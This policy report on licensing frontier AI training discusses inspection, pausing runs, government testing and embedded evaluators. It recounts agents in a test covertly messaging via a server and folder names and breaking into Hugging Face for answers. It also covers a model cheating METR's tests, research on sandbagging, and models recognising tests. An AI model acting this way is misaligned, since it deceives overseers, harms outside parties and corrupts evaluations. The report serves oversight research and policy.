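A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff linked the alert to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using a server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity caused the server to fail on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not understand that agents had been communicating. On 8 July, agents rebuilt the message board by hiding messages in folder names. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later.

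After the break-in, OpenAI used AI monitors to check the stored reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. The rates of unauthorised communication and of agents probing systems outside their task had both risen during the run. Training had rewarded some of the probing, which may have made it more common. An inspector with a graph of either rate could have asked about the increase weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using hindsight, so an inspector in June might have seen a weaker trend.

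OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning during many of its large training runs, but not during the July tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents in those tests entered Hugging Face's systems.

Incident-reporting rules could easily leave out attacks that happen during testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a draft US bill, dated 13 July, that would require reports of a short list of events, including loss of control and at least $100 million in damage, but only if they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked another company. A training licence should require reports of incidents in both training and testing, including failed attempts, since the first attempt, on 8 May, did no damage.

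### How often to inspect, and whether to pause

The first note on the server appeared sixty days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, so a monthly inspection might have caught the trend. But the second message board came only three days before the break-in, and no visiting inspector could rely on arriving in that time. The developer therefore needs continuous monitoring and staff with the authority to act on it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning runs and tests that give tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

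Inspections would then check the monitors and look for slower changes. Fixed dates would suit pretraining badly because runs differ so much in length. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, although it is an open question how to define a close enough resemblance. UK AISI also suggests testing when a model in training exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, an authority could inspect each time the compute doubled. In the earlier example, this would mean six inspections between 10²³ operations and the full 8 × 10²⁴. A serious incident, or a return to an older checkpoint because of misbehaviour, could trigger another.

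Most of this inspection need not delay the developer. Apollo notes that inspectors can test a checkpoint while training continues, whereas tests on a final model hold up its release. But the model keeps changing, and may become more dangerous, while inspectors wait for the results. The authority might therefore want training to pause at one or two points until it decides whether the run can continue. The end of pretraining is a natural point to pause, because the developer has a complete checkpoint and has not yet begun the main reinforcement learning stage.

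Pausing a run is technically simple, since training software already resumes runs from checkpoints after hardware failures. The main cost is idle chips. If a 70-day run costs $50 million and nearly all of it goes to computing, a two-week pause costs about $10 million unless the developer finds other work for the chips.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause training at this scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated computers for training. Some work resumed sooner under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release stopped for two weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It describes the cost and delay as significant.

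Pausing one model may not slow the company down. In August, after tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities, the company further restricted work on it. Help Net Security reports that computing for Astra-class models fell by about 59 per cent the following week, while other models received about 17 per cent more, which made up for most of the drop. An authority that ordered a pause would need the company's compute log to see how it reassigned the chips, and the order would have to cover any branch or copy of the paused model.

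## Testing the model and trusting the results

A regulator that has paused a run or must approve the finished model needs to know what the model can do and how it behaves. American and British officials already test frontier models before release, but only when the developer agrees.

### What CAISI and AISI receive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. Its early agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*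 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The British arrangement is also voluntary, although some American press reports in the spring described it as a system of prior approval. Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that developers let AISI review their models because they find the reviews useful.

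AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 show what such a review can achieve. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. After six hours of expert work, AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards on any hacking request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and went ahead with the release, which AISI had no power to stop.

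Government testers also need independence from the rest of the government. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls it the industry's main point of contact for testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a licensing authority's testers answered to the president's staff, it would have difficulty persuading a company that politics had not influenced its results.

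### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that brought the intelligence agencies into testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
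2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

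An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days instead of 30. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the order, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. Developers may ask about models under development, so the procedure could begin during training, but the order gives officials no power over the training run.

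Most of the framework's details are secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but a White House official said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect AISI's access. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta,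 2026).

Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret from developers, but that reason does not apply to the rules about who must submit a model, how long officials may keep it, or what happens if it does badly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objects to governing such important technology with rules that are secret and voluntary.

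Developers may see little more of the government's assessments than the public does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government only has to share its assessments "as appropriate", has no deadline for replying, and gives developers little scope to challenge a designation. The firm also considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. A company that volunteers a model could therefore be giving the government evidence for restricting it.

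### Approval in all but name

The order states that it does not authorise requiring a licence or any other permission to develop or release a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the decision to Amazon researchers who had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked it, and Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Fable 5 became publicly available again after 18 days.

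The next major release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" to a general launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author has ties to OpenAI, reach much the same conclusion.

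The White House disagrees. It said it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). That may be legally accurate, but a company has little practical choice if it expects an export order for refusing a request. Still, the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence workable, such as a published standard, a deadline and an appeal.

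| Arrangement | What the testers receive | When | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Major new models, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | None |
| AISI testing | Models and, in some cases, their safeguards | Before release | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

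A licensing law could compel access and let the authority refuse a license, but it would not make the test results more reliable. To rely on a result, the authority needs evidence that the tested model is the one people will use, that the test took place as described, that the tester drew out the model's full ability, and that the model behaved as it would outside the test.

### Is it the same model?

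After AISI reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so its finding about the safeguards applied only to the earlier version. Its finding about the model's hacking skill still held.

An inspector can check the weights with the same kind of hash used for checkpoints. The developer hands over the hash of the tested weights, and the computers that later serve the model recalculate it when they load the file. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 400 gigabytes of weights in the 200-billion-parameter example would take less than seven minutes.

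Even a harmless change to the weights would alter the hash. For example, developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. The inspector could repeat the conversion, confirm that it produces the released file, and rerun a few tests to see whether compression has changed the model's behaviour. A full retest after every conversion would waste both sides' time.

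The hash of the weights does not cover the filters, standing instructions or tools around a model, and the changes in GPT-5.5 were to these. The developer would have to commit to all of them and report any later change. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and can prove which code and weights it loaded. The inspector could then compare the records from the test with those from everyday use. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government.

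An inspector who can reach the model only through an interface can make a weaker check that the released model is the approved one. Before release, the inspector records the probabilities the model assigns to the next words of some secret texts, then requests them again after release. Identical weights should produce nearly identical numbers. The second set of requests should come from ordinary customer accounts, because the developer might recognise the inspector's account and connect it to the approved model. If the interface does not reveal probabilities, as many commercial ones do not, the inspector would have to compare a larger number of written answers.

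### Was the test run as described?

Much of the evidence in a developer's model card comes from tests the developer ran itself. Even if every number is genuine, the report can mislead by leaving out unsuccessful or inconvenient attempts. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50 per cent on a kind of hacking task, and a test consists of 100 such tasks. Chance alone gives the score a standard error of 5 percentage points. A developer that ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score would, on average, report about 42 per cent.

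The authority can require the developer to fix the test plan in advance. The developer would give the authority a hash of the test code, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules, and later hand over the transcripts of every attempt. Graders make mistakes, so the inspector should read and rescore a sample of the transcripts. Repeating the test on the authority's own machines gives even better evidence, especially with new questions of the same difficulty.

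Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do this. OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the training in response. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still have to trust that the company ran it as reported.

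A regulator should also be wary of a rule that lets each party choose how to score the transcripts. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the results can depend on that choice.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated the model in June 2026, with more access than an ordinary customer would have. According to METR, OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions, both through an interface
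- the model's raw reasoning text
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents
- updated answers to the main claims in a questionnaire on risk

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so a strong model's result depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks.

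GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests its program had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR gives no percentage for the cheating it detected, but says the rate was higher than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It also says the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

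The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it could not. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

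METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable judgement, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own scores, which an independent evaluation is supposed to check.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But METR warns that the evaluation should not count as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

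These terms are not unusual. Under the contract extracts OpenAI published in 2025, everything an unreleased model writes is confidential, and assessors need written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of their results, and some decline the payment. A licensing authority would need the right to reach and publish its conclusions without the developer's consent, even if it had to keep the technical details secret.

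### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. If a tester does this poorly, the results reflect the tester's skill as much as the model's. Safeguards are one obstacle, so OpenAI has given some outside testers "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Other obstacles include poor instructions, missing tools and too little computing time per answer.

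The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. An attacker who can try 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An authority should base the number of test attempts on how many a real attacker could make. It also has to decide how much skilled help to give the model, since a tester with 30 days may not find methods that thousands of users discover in a year.

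A harder problem is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI exercise in which one team trained five models, some of them to sandbag under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team could not reliably identify them by questioning the models, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Programs that read the models' activations worked better but were also open to deception.

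Further training was the most successful method. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance, while changes to the instructions were unreliable. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This hardly matters for a licence, because the authority wants to know the most the model can do, whatever the reason it did less at first. To find out, it needs permission to fine-tune the model.

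The models in that exercise held back because researchers had trained them to. A model might also hold back without anyone intending it, for instance if training taught it to object to some kinds of work and it did that work badly instead of refusing.

An inspector could look for this by giving a model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research to improve models' capabilities in the other. Suppose the model completes 10 per cent of the graded items in the first version and 16 per cent in the second.

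An inspector who used only the first version would record 10 per cent and have no reason to suspect that the model could do better. Tests of hacking or biology also ask a model to do things it might consider wrong, so an authority could include such pairs in those tests.

A tester needs about 490 independent items in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the number further.

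### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations, and the agent transcripts matter most for hacking and loss of control.

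*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written principles against deception, and the rate at which it took covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more frequent when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the rate outside a test could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

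Newer models still show signs of the problem. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In Anthropic's audit, Fable 5.2 seemed the most aware of the four models compared.

Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by replaying real requests or using copies of real company systems, but this helps only until models learn to recognize the copies. Reading a model's reasoning won't reveal that it suspects a test unless it writes that down. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the tests with real use. If monitors find ten times as many attempts to get round restrictions in the company's internal use as in the tests, the tests have understated the problem. The authority would need the monitoring records from both, and enough real use for rare events to appear, so it can't make this comparison before the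 model is in use.

### What a licence can require

These difficulties mostly affect reassuring results, which suggest that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that carries out a simulated attack on a company network has shown it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested or the tester had prepared badly. Defenders of testing can fairly say that this is the result an authority most needs. AISI's finding about GPT-5.5 did not depend on trusting OpenAI.

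A model can pass a hacking test by cheating, for example by finding the answer file. That shows skill at finding files, which may be worrying but is different from skill at hacking. An inspector therefore has to read the transcript of a successful attempt before treating it as proof of hacking ability. This is usually feasible because only the successful attempts need reading.

A failure supports a much weaker conclusion than a success does. If a model fails in all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for repeated training segments. Even this limit assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform, and it applies only to the instructions, tools and training the tester used, which someone may soon improve on.

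A licence can treat a model's success at a dangerous task differently from its failure. A confirmed success could stop the run or trigger stricter security at once. A failure should let training continue only for a limited period, after which the developer would have to test again with the best methods then available. The authority could also set its limit some way below the level it considers dangerous, in case the test missed some of the model's ability. Too wide a margin would hold up harmless models, and no one yet has good data on how wide it should be.

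If a developer faces consequences only when a test elicits a dangerous capability, it gains by testing badly. The licence therefore has to specify the testing effort as well as the result, including the removal of safeguards, some fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the computing power available for each. The authority's own staff should repeat the most important tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the government should not accept claims about AI on institutional faith when it could ask for verifiable evidence.

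The licence must also say what happens when a test gives no clear answer. Suppose it forbade training a model beyond a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by METR's usual method, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours and an interval that just reaches the limit, but it would fail by either of the other methods. The run would stop if the developer had to prove that the model was under the limit, but continue if the authority had to prove that it was over, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the Secretary of Commerce. Putting the whole burden on the developer would be unworkable if it meant proving that a model lacks an ability, so the law would have to define how much testing without finding the ability is enough.

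Tests of a model's behaviour can miss faults that the model conceals. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer such faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. A regulator that rewarded a falling rate of detected misbehaviour could therefore reward concealment. METR considers it impossible to rule out such concealment with ordinary tests before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

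## Evaluators working inside the company

A developer's internal systems contain evidence that no test of a finished model can provide, such as which activity the monitors cover, which alerts staff dismissed and why engineers went back to an older checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures and controls as on the model. Until recently, developers often let outsiders test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In the second half of 2026, a few evaluators began working inside the companies for weeks or months at a time, on terms they had to negotiate.

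### From a questionnaire to a desk in the office

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the AI agents that the four companies used internally and collected non-public information through a questionnaire. It wanted to know whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without the company's knowledge or control. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust against the company's security measures. METR thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had allowed.

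Answers to a questionnaire are still declarations, and the evidence behind them can be thin. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An evaluator inside the company could interview those employees and look at the work they had in mind when they answered.

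The break-in at Hugging Face in July increased support for embedding evaluators in AI companies. In September, Anthropic promised to give these evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on the 12th. OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord, and presents its current programme as fulfilling them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger.

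METR's staff had already been at Anthropic for a month by then. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory).

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team at OpenAI, whose members would together do about two years' work if all were full-time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest of these placements.

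| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 August to 29 October | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up AI research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
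| Access | Private version of a risk report; data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
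| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. This is close to the inspection that a licence would require, but it covers only one run, which OpenAI selected.

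Goodfire's placement, by contrast, is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, and Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An authority should not count the work as an independent inspection, though it may well make the models safer.

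METR and Transluce try to protect their independence by refusing fees. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide its devices and workspace. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the developer, but an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to come back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

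Both sides can have conflicts of interest, and OpenAI controls part of the screening. It must approve each member of Transluce's team and may check them for conflicts and security. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. A cooling-off period normally requires an evaluator to wait before taking a job with the company under review.

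The redaction rules improve on the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the whole report. An evaluator can now at least tell readers that something important is missing. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its placement easier to compare with others.

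A stricter rule bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. A model in training is nearly always internal-only, so the public would learn nothing from the work most relevant to a training licence. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it isn't a public authority.

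### The dispute over employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx also objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack.

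A company has some reason to keep outsiders out of Slack, which also contains personal matters and unrelated trade secrets. But Slack is a natural place to look for warnings that nobody followed up. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different teams at OpenAI had different parts of the evidence and did not connect them. An evaluator limited to one run and a list of approved colleagues could easily have missed the connection too.

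Under another rule, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee's account of, say, an abandoned branch of training might never reach the public if the only records are in systems Apollo can't open. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

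OpenAI defends the programme by saying that it has only begun. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says they have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he also points out that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

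In early December, the dispute turned to whether OpenAI was keeping to its November announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a Nightingale memo describing the access as "insufficient to assess the claims" in Apollo's remit. Apollo had already said that even the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

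The two sides may yet agree on wider access, but the evaluator found out only after signing how much it could inspect, and could do little about it except complain in public. A licence would need to set the minimum access before the run begins.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of the arrangement, because it has produced a full report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models, and how much of the increase is due to AI doing the research. Amodei's proposed limits on self-improving AI would depend on such measurements.

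The main evidence open to readers is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR compared how fast these scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models were gaining about as much in one year as they previously had in two.

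The result depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR then combined the index with its interviews and the internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged Anthropic to be improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*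 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

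Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. An account of exactly how AI speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be bad for Anthropic and, if faster progress is dangerous, for everyone else. But the redactions matter more than they would if they covered only simple measurements, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts cannot argue that the same evidence points to 1.3 or to 3.

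METR still found something that outsiders could not have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR could read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

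The public statement accurately reported the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. A regulator who only asked whether the statement was true might have been satisfied. METR noticed the omission because it had both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted non-public evidence for this view but allowed METR to publish the view itself, which counts in favour of the arrangement. One report can't show how the company would treat a more damaging conclusion.

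A licensing authority would need the unredacted report. The authority could give METR's analysis to a second team with the same access and see whether that team reached a similar estimate. The public would still see only the shorter version, but someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator would have checked the reasoning.

### Verifying or falsifying specific claims

METR could choose its method because it had a fairly open question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a more structured approach to the danger Apollo studies, which is that a model will covertly undermine its developer. Under this approach, the developer makes specific safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, and the public gets a report. Apollo takes much of the approach from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and regards it as a minimal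 starting point.

OpenAI has adopted similar language. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine these cases for training and internal use as well as release, and to check that staff followed the conditions in them. It also wants developers to have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

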